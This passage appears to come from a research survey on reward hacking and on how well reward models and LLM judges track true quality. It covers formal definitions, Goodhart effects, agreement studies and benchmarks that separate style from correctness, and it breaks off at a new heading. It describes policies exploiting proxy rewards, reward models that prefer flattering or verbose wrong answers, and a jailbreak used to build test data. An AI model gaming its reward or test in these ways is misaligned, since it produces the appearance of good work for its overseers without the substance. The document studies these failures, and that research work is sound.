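A score that weights quality and form equally, with no correlation between them (a = b = 1 and ρ = 0), correlates 0.71 with quality. Best-of-16 selection with this score raises quality by 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect score. The gain is about 70% of the maximum possible, even though half of what the score measures is unrelated to quality.

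Suppose form counts twice as much as quality in the score, and answers with better form tend to have lower quality (a = 1, b = 2, ρ = −0.6). The correlation between score and quality is then −0.12. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers improves form by 1.53 standard deviations on average and lowers quality by 0.22.

Both effects grow slowly as the number of draws, n, increases. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-n, gives √(2 log n) as an upper limit on the average highest draw. With 1,000 draws, that average is 3.24, and picking by the first score raises quality by 2.29, while picking by the second lowers it by 0.40.

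Whether selection raises or lowers quality depends on the sign of a + bρ. With positive weights, selection lowers quality only if ρ is below −a/b, which cannot happen if quality has at least as much weight as form, because a correlation cannot be lower than −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved a related result for normal variables in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They showed that if the goal varies more than the error in the score, the goal keeps rising with the score, even when the goal and error are correlated.

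Some traits plausibly trade off steeply enough to do harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely concise. Similarly, under a word limit, a polished introduction can leave no room for a necessary warning.

An imperfect score therefore need not do harm. Under normal distributions, it lowers quality only when form has the greater weight and trades off steeply against quality. In other settings, harm can come from heavy-tailed errors, in which a few answers get enormous undeserved scores, or from easy ways to score highly that the training data did not cover.

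### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable. If policies can assign any probabilities to their actions, the only exceptions are a reward that is the same for all policies and a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

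A proxy reward can rank all individual answers correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose the true rewards of a full correct answer, a short correct answer and a wrong answer are 10, 9 and 0, and the proxy gives them 10, 1 and 0. The proxy's pairwise accuracy is 100%. A policy that always gives the short answer has a true reward of 9 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half averages 5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

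The same example shows how strict the definition is. A policy that maximized this proxy would always give the full correct answer, the best possible outcome. The theorem establishes that a harmful step exists but not whether training would take it, so hackability, as Skalse and colleagues put it, "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also assumes a set of policies with no gaps, so that small changes in probability are always possible. With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. For instance, if a robot can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms, a proxy that counts only two of them is unhackable. A proxy that counts only one room, such as the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning the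 attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to ordinary use. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy. By this definition, the second score in the selection example was not a proxy, because it correlated negatively with quality from the start.

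They also proved a lower limit on the change in true reward, measured in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy. The result does not require normal distributions, but the new policy must not give answers that the starting policy never gives. For a normally distributed score that correlates 0.71 with quality, the formula guarantees that best-of-4 raises quality by at least 0.32 standard deviations. For best-of-16, it guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 0.20 standard deviations. The gain of 1.25 in the selection example therefore depended on the assumption that quality and form were jointly normal.

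Both definitions can leave out improvements that were possible but didn't happen. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead compares a model trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. By that measure, the first selection example fell short by 0.52 standard deviations of quality, even though quality improved.

### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

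El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied when a high score on a measure implies a good result on the true goal. They modeled the measure as the goal plus an independent error and found that the answer depends on how often very large errors occur. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the error follows an exponential distribution, selecting for higher scores improves the goal until it levels off, after which further selection neither helps nor harms. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top candidates becomes negative, and further selection makes the goal worse.

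For errors of this last kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. That means keeping at least about the top half if the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% if it is 0.99. Best-of-16 keeps the top 6%, which would require a correlation of about 0.998.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a glitch that adds a huge bonus to its score. The bonus varies in size and is unrelated to quality. A batch of 16 answers contains a glitch only 1.6% of the time, so which answer scores highest nearly always depends on the ordinary part of the score. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten answers with glitches, so the one with the largest bonus wins, and its quality is only average.

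The usual KL penalty does not rule out high reward without better answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors make the reward heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but no higher true quality. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme scores are then common enough that producing them slightly more often adds little divergence but greatly raises the average. Training may not find such policies, since the theorem shows only that they exist.

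Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality. They doubt that independence holds in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example without independence, in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors fall on the worst candidates. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal to its minimum.

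Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found no scores extreme enough for the theorem to apply. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and two small models are weak evidence about other reward models.

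### Cheap routes the data did not cover

The results on selection and tails assume a fixed distribution of answers, but training changes it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the usual pattern. Early in training, high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Stronger optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those answers.

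Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator. When people drive, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. A policy trained to raise average speed had its self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind the blockade did not move. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the data behind the correlation contained no such case.

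A chatbot rewarded for resembling approved answers may learn to avoid answering. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, proves that if a score depends on surface features and has no penalty for abstaining, the best policy is never to commit to an answer. Under such a score, legal vocabulary and careful caveats earn full marks with or without a conclusion. The proof does not cover scores that check the conclusion, such as those from a verifier or a rubric that requires the right one.

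### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank answers accurately and still be a poor guide for training. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and got better results from moderately accurate reward models than from highly accurate ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. If the answers a policy usually gives all get nearly the same score, training pushes the policy only weakly in any direction.

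Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and score 0.501, and the other half are wrong and score 0.500. Every correct answer outscores every wrong one, but the variance is a million times smaller than with scores of 1 and 0, so the lower bound on the time is 100 times higher. Rescaling the scores to increase the variance may not be possible, because the proof limits scores to the range from −1 to 1, and the reward model may use most of that range for terrible answers that the policy hardly ever gives.

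They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to give a high score to one good answer that the policy already produces fairly often. This result assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, while the limit on training time also holds for ordinary language models. Both results assume exact calculations and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, which meet neither assumption, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward.

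The variance of the reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a score that works for one policy can be nearly useless for another. For example, word overlap with an expert's answer may give different scores to the attempts of a policy that already writes somewhat like the expert. But if a policy's answers share almost no phrases with the expert's, its right and wrong attempts both score close to zero.

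## Agreement studies: how often resemblance scores match human judgement

Researchers can check a score without training anything on it by measuring its pairwise accuracy, or agreement, which is how often it ranks two answers in the same order as people who have already compared them. No scorer can reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If they all departed from a common view at random, with the same probability on every pair, each followed it about 84% of the time. A scorer that always followed the common view would therefore match a single contractor's choices only about 84% of the time.

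### Early failures

Older studies of word overlap were discouraging. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. The paper also showed that cutting a translation wherever two neighboring words fail to match the reference, then shuffling the pieces, can produce thousands of different sentences with much the same score. It advised researchers to use BLEU to track small changes to one system, not to compare systems that work in different ways.

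Krishna, Roy and Iyyer found a worse problem with ROUGE-L in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021). On questions that call for a paragraph of explanation, repeating the question five times got a ROUGE-L score competitive with those of real systems, and so did returning a random training answer written for some other question. Good explanations of the same thing can share few words, so a correct answer scores little higher than an irrelevant one in the same style.

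### Word overlap on chatbot answers

Chang and colleagues, who again included Iyyer, got a much better result from BLEU in 2025. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They dropped ties and very short or long texts, which left 889 pairs. Language models wrote the reference answers.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with voters |
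|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Trained reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Trained reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

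The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would put it behind the smaller one. With 889 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU's deficit is small whichever figure for the larger model is correct.

Always choosing the longer answer is a better baseline than guessing. BLEU beat this baseline by 9.1 points, about three quarters of the reward models' margins of 11.6 and 12.5 points. Length also contributes to BLEU's result. Chang and colleagues tested BLEU's brevity penalty and its matching of word sequences separately, and neither reached high agreement with human judgement.

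Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the references. BLEU did worse than the length rule when the smallest model's answers served as references. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's references gave higher agreement than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time and Claude eleventh. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers under comparison, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, agreement tended to fall as the gap in length grew (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that a long reference adds so many unmatched word sequences that the useful matches hardly affect the score.

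They also ran a larger test on 18,219 pairs, divided by subject. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, which made up about a sixth of the data. They attribute the poor results mainly to the many ways of writing the same expression. This weakness is serious because a small difference in wording separates a right answer from a wrong one most often in mathematics.

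One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell what a BLEU score reflects. A user asked whether a piece of financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply as a JSON object, a format that programs can read. One chatbot used JSON and the other replied in ordinary prose. BLEU gave the JSON reply 8.7 out of 100 and the prose reply 2.7, and the voter also preferred the JSON reply. Chang and colleagues present this as evidence that BLEU captures both format and factual accuracy. Both chatbots said the advice was fraudulent, so the example supports only the claim about format, although the user did ask for that format.

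The references probably explain part of the contrast with the 2021 result. The votes date from 2023, but strong models from 2024 and 2025 wrote most of the references. When two answers are compared, the one that shares more with a much better chatbot's answer is likely to be better. The comparison may be less informative when the answers are already as good as the reference.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with the voters about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either one alone, which suggests that the reward model misses some of what a reference provides.

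### The raters' favorite as the reference

Dou and colleagues tested their reward model, POLAR, on a task similar to the second stage of its training. The answer people ranked first served as the reference, and POLAR had to score the second-ranked answer above the third. They used RMB, a public benchmark with 3,162 questions, and a set of real user requests whose answers human annotators had ranked.

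On STEM questions, the larger POLAR model ranked 81.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 54.8% for the best of five rival reward models. In creative writing, it ranked 85.5% correctly, compared with 57.9% for the best rival. POLAR's gains in most other areas must have been much smaller, because its average lead over WorldPM, a rival with 72 billion parameters, was 5.8 points.

This design favors a resemblance score whatever the raters cared about. Suppose they ranked three answers purely by length, and the answers had 300, 250 and 100 words. The second answer differs from the first, which is the reference, by 50 words and the third differs by 200, so a scorer that compares lengths ranks the pair correctly. If the raters had ranked by number of correct claims, a scorer that compares those numbers would also get the pair right. A high result therefore shows that POLAR responds to something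 the raters valued, but not what it was. That may be enough for a developer whose references come from the people whose judgment the model should follow.

The competing models were also at a disadvantage because they had not been trained to use a reference. Dou and colleagues tested each one with and without the reference in the prompt and kept the better result. Versions of POLAR that skipped its first training stage, in which it learns to tell policies apart, were still competitive at ranking. Much of POLAR's lead on this test may therefore come from having a reference and being trained to use it.

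### Language models as judges

Shi and colleagues isolate the effect of the reference better, because they tested the same judges with and without one. The judges were 11 open language models, which chose between two answers at a time from five human-labeled datasets. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The table gives the judges' average agreement with the human labels.

| Dataset | No reference | RefMatch | RefEval |
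|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| MTBench | 70.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum | 71.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| HREF | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| Average | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% |

RefMatch, in which the judge picks the answer more similar to the reference, is the purest resemblance score of the three. Judges using it agreed with people more often than judges who assessed quality without a reference. Agreement was another 1.4 points higher with RefEval, in which judges assess quality with the reference as an aid. This is some of the best evidence that resemblance can track what people want, although RefMatch judges are instructed to look past shared words and layout when an answer fails to follow the instruction.

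Judges needed instructions on how to use the reference. Two earlier prompts that supplied GPT-4o's answer with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. With the first of these prompts, a judge that wrote its own reference did almost as well, at 73.3%.

Weak judges gained most from references. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% without a reference to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B fell slightly. GPT-4o's answer presumably adds little information that a strong judge lacks. In a smaller test on LLMBar-Adversarial, however, human-edited references improved the judgments of frontier models. References also raised agreement among the judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of pairs. This is useful if the reference is right, but an error in it could mislead all the judges at once.

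References had their largest effect in long-form writing. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with backgrounds in writing rate machine-written texts from 1 to 5. They tested whether an LLM judge put pairs of these texts in the same order as the human ratings did. The judge's full prompt included a rubric, a list of desirable traits and a reference. The reference was usually by a professional writer, but in about a tenth of cases the researchers used a model's text that had beaten the professional's in a blind comparison.

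When the task was to write a complete text from a short brief, the judge agreed with the experts on 92% of pairs. Agreement fell to 76% without the traits, 72% without the rubric and 56% without the reference. On three other tasks (filling a gap, expanding an outline and revising a draft), removing the reference cut agreement from 88–90% to 64–72%.

All of these percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 pairs per task. If that was the sample size, the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points, much less than the 36-point drop. It is odd that a judge with a detailed rubric did little better than guessing, when the weaker judges in Shi and colleagues' study averaged 73.7% with neither a rubric nor a reference. One possible reason is that the judge in *RAVEL* gave each text a score, and several pages of competent prose may be hard to grade without an example of what a professional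 would write.

### Agreement with correctness

Most of these studies measured whether a score matches people's preferences, but Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured whether it matches the truth. They collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a known answer, and paired every question with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people checked each label. They then tested reward models that see no reference answer on these pairs and compared the results with the same models' accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of chosen and rejected answers.

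| Reward model | RewardBench | VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| InternLM2-Reward, 20B | 92.2% | 65.4% |
| InternLM2-Reward, 7B | 90.0% | 69.6% |
| GRM, 8B | 88.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM, 72B | 82.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2-Math-RM, 72B | 75.5% | 75.9% |

The two models made for mathematics came last on RewardBench and first on VerifyBench. The smaller reward model in Chang and colleagues' study, which agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters 76.7% of the time, is a version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. On VerifyBench, the Skywork model picked the correct response only 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

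A hypothetical example shows how these figures are compatible. In 40 of 100 pairs, exactly one answer is correct and voters always choose it. The other 60 pairs differ only in style. A scorer that agrees with voters on 60% of the first group and 85% of the second agrees with them on 75 pairs overall. That rate looks respectable, but the scorer is only slightly better than guessing on the pairs where just one answer is correct.

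Giving the judge a reference closed most of this gap. Yan and colleagues asked language models to mark single responses as right or wrong, with and without the known answer. Qwen3-32B was accurate 95.8% of the time with the answer and 78.9% without it. Most other judges were 5 to 19 points less accurate without it, though a 1-billion-parameter model did no better with it. The references were numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short phrases. These have little tone or length to imitate, so a response can resemble them almost only in content.

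Judging this kind of resemblance still takes some understanding. The judges often rejected correct responses that listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge, GPT-4o, was right on 72.6% of them. Since 709 of the responses were wrong, rejecting every one would have scored 70.9%. Larger models tended to err by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones.

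### Expert judgment of research proposals

Some expert judgments have no reference answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such judgment, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

The experts disagreed at first. Four researchers read each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% among revised preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%. A more common calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of those pairs.

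Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but performed near chance here, so skill at other tasks did not obviously carry over to this one.

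Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers it.

A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the model used very little text to reason and could not search the web. Better labels might narrow or widen the gap. Still, the 53% suggests that a reward model trained on experts' first impressions of such proposals would learn mostly noise.

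*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later papers in place of the reference answers that research proposals lack. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature that stopped at 2025, and the benchmark scores each model by how closely its proposals match what researchers in the same field published in 2026. Experts also reviewed proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. They rated lowest the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so resemblance in content went with expert approval here, though the experts may partly have been rewarding ideas that were popular in their field. The AI proposals fell short of the papers least in presentation and most in expected success, so a score based on presentation would have missed most of the difference.

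### From ranking answers to optimizing them

The selection example in the previous section helps to interpret an agreement rate. If a score and a rater's judgment are jointly normal with correlation r, they put a random pair of answers in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A score that weighs quality and an unrelated surface form equally has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and it agrees 75% of the time with a rater who judges quality perfectly. A score that measures form alone has the same correlation and agreement with the judgements of a rater who weighs quality and form equally. Selecting answers by the first score raises their quality, while selecting by the second leaves it unchanged. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases in an agreement study unless they also check the answers by some other means.

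This matters because raters like some surface features. The length rule's success on Chatbot Arena shows that voters tend to choose longer answers, though some are presumably longer because they contain more useful information.

Agreement studies also leave out most of the odd answers that a policy may move toward in training, such as the repeated questions that scored so well on ROUGE-L. Dou and colleagues found that the two sizes of POLAR ranked answers about equally well, but the larger one trained better policies. Versions without the first training stage were competitive at ranking but clearly worse as rewards. Across five sources of references, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between BLEU's agreement with voters and the benchmark results of the policy it trained, though five cases are too few to establish even that weak correlation.

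In one small experiment, a more accurate judge of correctness also selected better training data. Yan and colleagues had judges filter 64 attempted solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, then trained a model on the solutions each judge accepted. Solutions accepted by Qwen3-4B, which scored 92.0% on *VerifyBench*, produced a better model than those accepted by Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 73.1%. But the judges did not reward the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not learn to fool them, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot detect reward hacking.

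## Controlled tests that separate style from correctness

To test whether a reward model responds to correctness or to presentation, researchers build pairs of answers in which presentation does not predict correctness. They can vary the style of right and wrong answers, or keep the style fixed and introduce errors into the content.

### Nine pairings for each question

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varied the style. The benchmark has 1,327 questions on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and a wrong answer. For the chat questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct answer. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, to make it insert factual errors, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that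 failed. For safety, a refusal counts as the correct answer to harmful questions and the wrong answer to harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

The original answers were detailed and used Markdown, the markup behind headings, bold text and bulleted lists. GPT-4o made two plainer versions of each, first by removing the Markdown and then by summarizing the text. The correct chat answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 without it and 40 in summary. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one give nine pairings. Compared with the wrong answer, the correct answer has a richer style in the Easy pairings, the same style in the Normal pairings and a plainer style in the Hard pairings.

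The table shows how often FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, preferred the correct chat answer in each pairing.

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed, with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

FsfairX could detect most of the errors, because it chose the correct answer in 83.6% of pairs when both answers were short. But when the wrong answers were detailed, it chose the same short correct answers only 3.8% of the time. Adding Markdown to the wrong answer had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 66.1% to 49.7% when the correct answer was detailed plain text.

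The effect of length may be partly legitimate. Cutting an answer from 351 tokens to 40 removes information as well as padding, and some readers would prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence. The Markdown pairings are a cleaner test of style because GPT-4o was told to leave the content unchanged.

In another example from the same paper, the correct answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat, a physicist's thought experiment, said that it illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer changed only "superposition" to "entanglement". A second made the same change and added a closing remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. The reward model URM scored the correct answer 4.48, the first wrong answer 4.47 and the second 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that a rater would be about equally likely to choose the correct answer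 or the first wrong one, and would choose the longer wrong answer over the correct one 54% of the time.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

A scorer that always chose the richer style would get 100% on Easy pairings, about 50% on Normal ones and 0% on Hard ones, while one that ignored style would get the same result on all three. Liu and Yao's team tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and most fell between these two patterns.

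*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested INF-ORM, which led RewardBench in December 2025. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 on a widely used preference dataset.

| Reward model | Tested | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
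| Nemotron-Reward, 340B | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-Instruct, 10.7B | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 reward model, 9B | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 2026 | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest overall score in 2024. It got 89.0% of Easy pairings right, far more than guessing would, but only 46.6% of Hard ones, which is close to chance. If its score gaps were normally distributed with the same spread in each setting, correctness and a richer style each shifted the average gap by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, so they nearly canceled out in the Hard pairings. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, where it usually gave the higher score to the incorrect answer with the richer style.

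SOLAR-Instruct must have had the opposite preference, favoring plainer answers, because it did better when the wrong answer had the richer style.

INF-ORM was more accurate than Skywork-Reward in every setting, but its gap between Easy and Hard was still 40 points. Style affects the Skywork-V2 series less. Its developers trained it on 26 million curated preference pairs, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe its robustness to length and formatting as state of the art. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the smaller models in the series, and the one with 3 billion parameters got 69.4% on Hard pairings when every question counted equally. Weighting the four subjects equally, as the table does, gives about 65%, which is still far above the larger 2024 model's 46.6%.

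### Good style, damaged substance

The HARVE paper also introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs that keeps the style fixed and makes one answer worse. The researchers built 784 of the pairs around questions of law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while preserving its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The faulty answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from an older benchmark, LLMBar, and do not have matched lengths.

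Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. The table covers only the matched pairs, 62 to 70 for each fault.

| Fault in the worse answer | Average of eight models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses who must prove the case | 97% | 87% to 100% |
| Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 87% | 64% to 99% |
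| Bends the reasoning toward the user's wishes | 84% | 51% to 99% |
| Adds heavier legal jargon | 78% | 61% to 87% |
| Cites invented cases | 77% | 34% to 98% |
| Adds real citations that don't support the point | 71% | 46% to 96% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 62% | 46% to 79% |
| Removes words such as "likely" | 60% | 21% to 77% |

The top row is good evidence that reward models measure more than surface features. Reversing the burden of proof leaves the tone, length and citations almost unchanged, yet six of the eight models detected the error every time. The models probably learned the rule as a simple fact during pretraining. They did much worse when the faulty answer left out one element of a legal test, which a model can detect only if it has learned what the answer should contain.

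Some of the other rows are harder to interpret. The jargon rewrites preserve the legal conclusion, so they test a preference for plain writing more than an ability to find errors. A reward model also cannot look up whether a cited case exists. In the paper's printed example, the good answer cites no cases, so a model could do well on the test of invented cases just by penalizing citations.

In the bottom row, which concerns confidence, the 3-billion-parameter GRM reward model preferred the overconfident legal answer in almost 79% of pairs. OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT's reward model had instead learned to reward hedging. Reward models can evidently learn either preference, depending on their training data.

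Larger models did not always score higher. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9% overall, behind Skywork models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

### Votes for the plainer answer

Rewritten answers may have features that ordinary answers lack. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with Arena-StyleConflict, a test made of 1,000 pairs of real chatbot answers from a large public set of votes. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and uses at least as much Markdown, but the voter preferred the shorter one.

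Five reward models agreed with the voters on 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs. The average was 32.8%, much worse than guessing. On an ordinary sample, two reward models in the study by Chang and colleagues agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters about three-quarters of the time.

The choice of pairs explains part of the drop. If people usually prefer the longer answer, a scorer that predicts votes well has to give length some weight, so it will do worse than usual on pairs where voters preferred the shorter one. A set of unusual votes probably also contains more careless votes. Because voters preferred the shorter answer in every pair, a scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get 100% regardless of content. The test can reveal a preference for rich style, but a high score does not show that a scorer can recognize good content.

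### Changing one thing at a time

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B solve each problem 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct and one wrong solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then made the correct solutions wordier, raising their average to 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one as often after this change as before it.

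All five reward models in the test were biased, but in different directions. The oldest, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long. It usually chose the correct solution when that was the longer one, which made it look accurate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did worse when the correct solution was wordy, sometimes choosing a concise wrong solution instead.

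A grader could fairly take marks off a 477-word solution to a simple problem, but not so many that a wrong solution scores higher. However, part of the drop may be due to mistakes that an 8-billion-parameter model introduced when it wrote the longer versions, and a reward model should penalize those.

Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it. When only the correct answer had the phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Moving the correct answer to a different place in the list of options also changed how often the models chose it, by 2% to 28%.

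Another test kept the answers the same but added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models had answered correctly. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A reward model that can choose the right answer can therefore still give a higher score to one that agrees with the user.

The group found a weaker preference for the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then compared this with the reward. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in size, or about 1% of the variation in the rankings, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This form of resemblance has nothing to do with correctness, and it affected the newest reward models as much as the oldest.

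### What a style repair can gain

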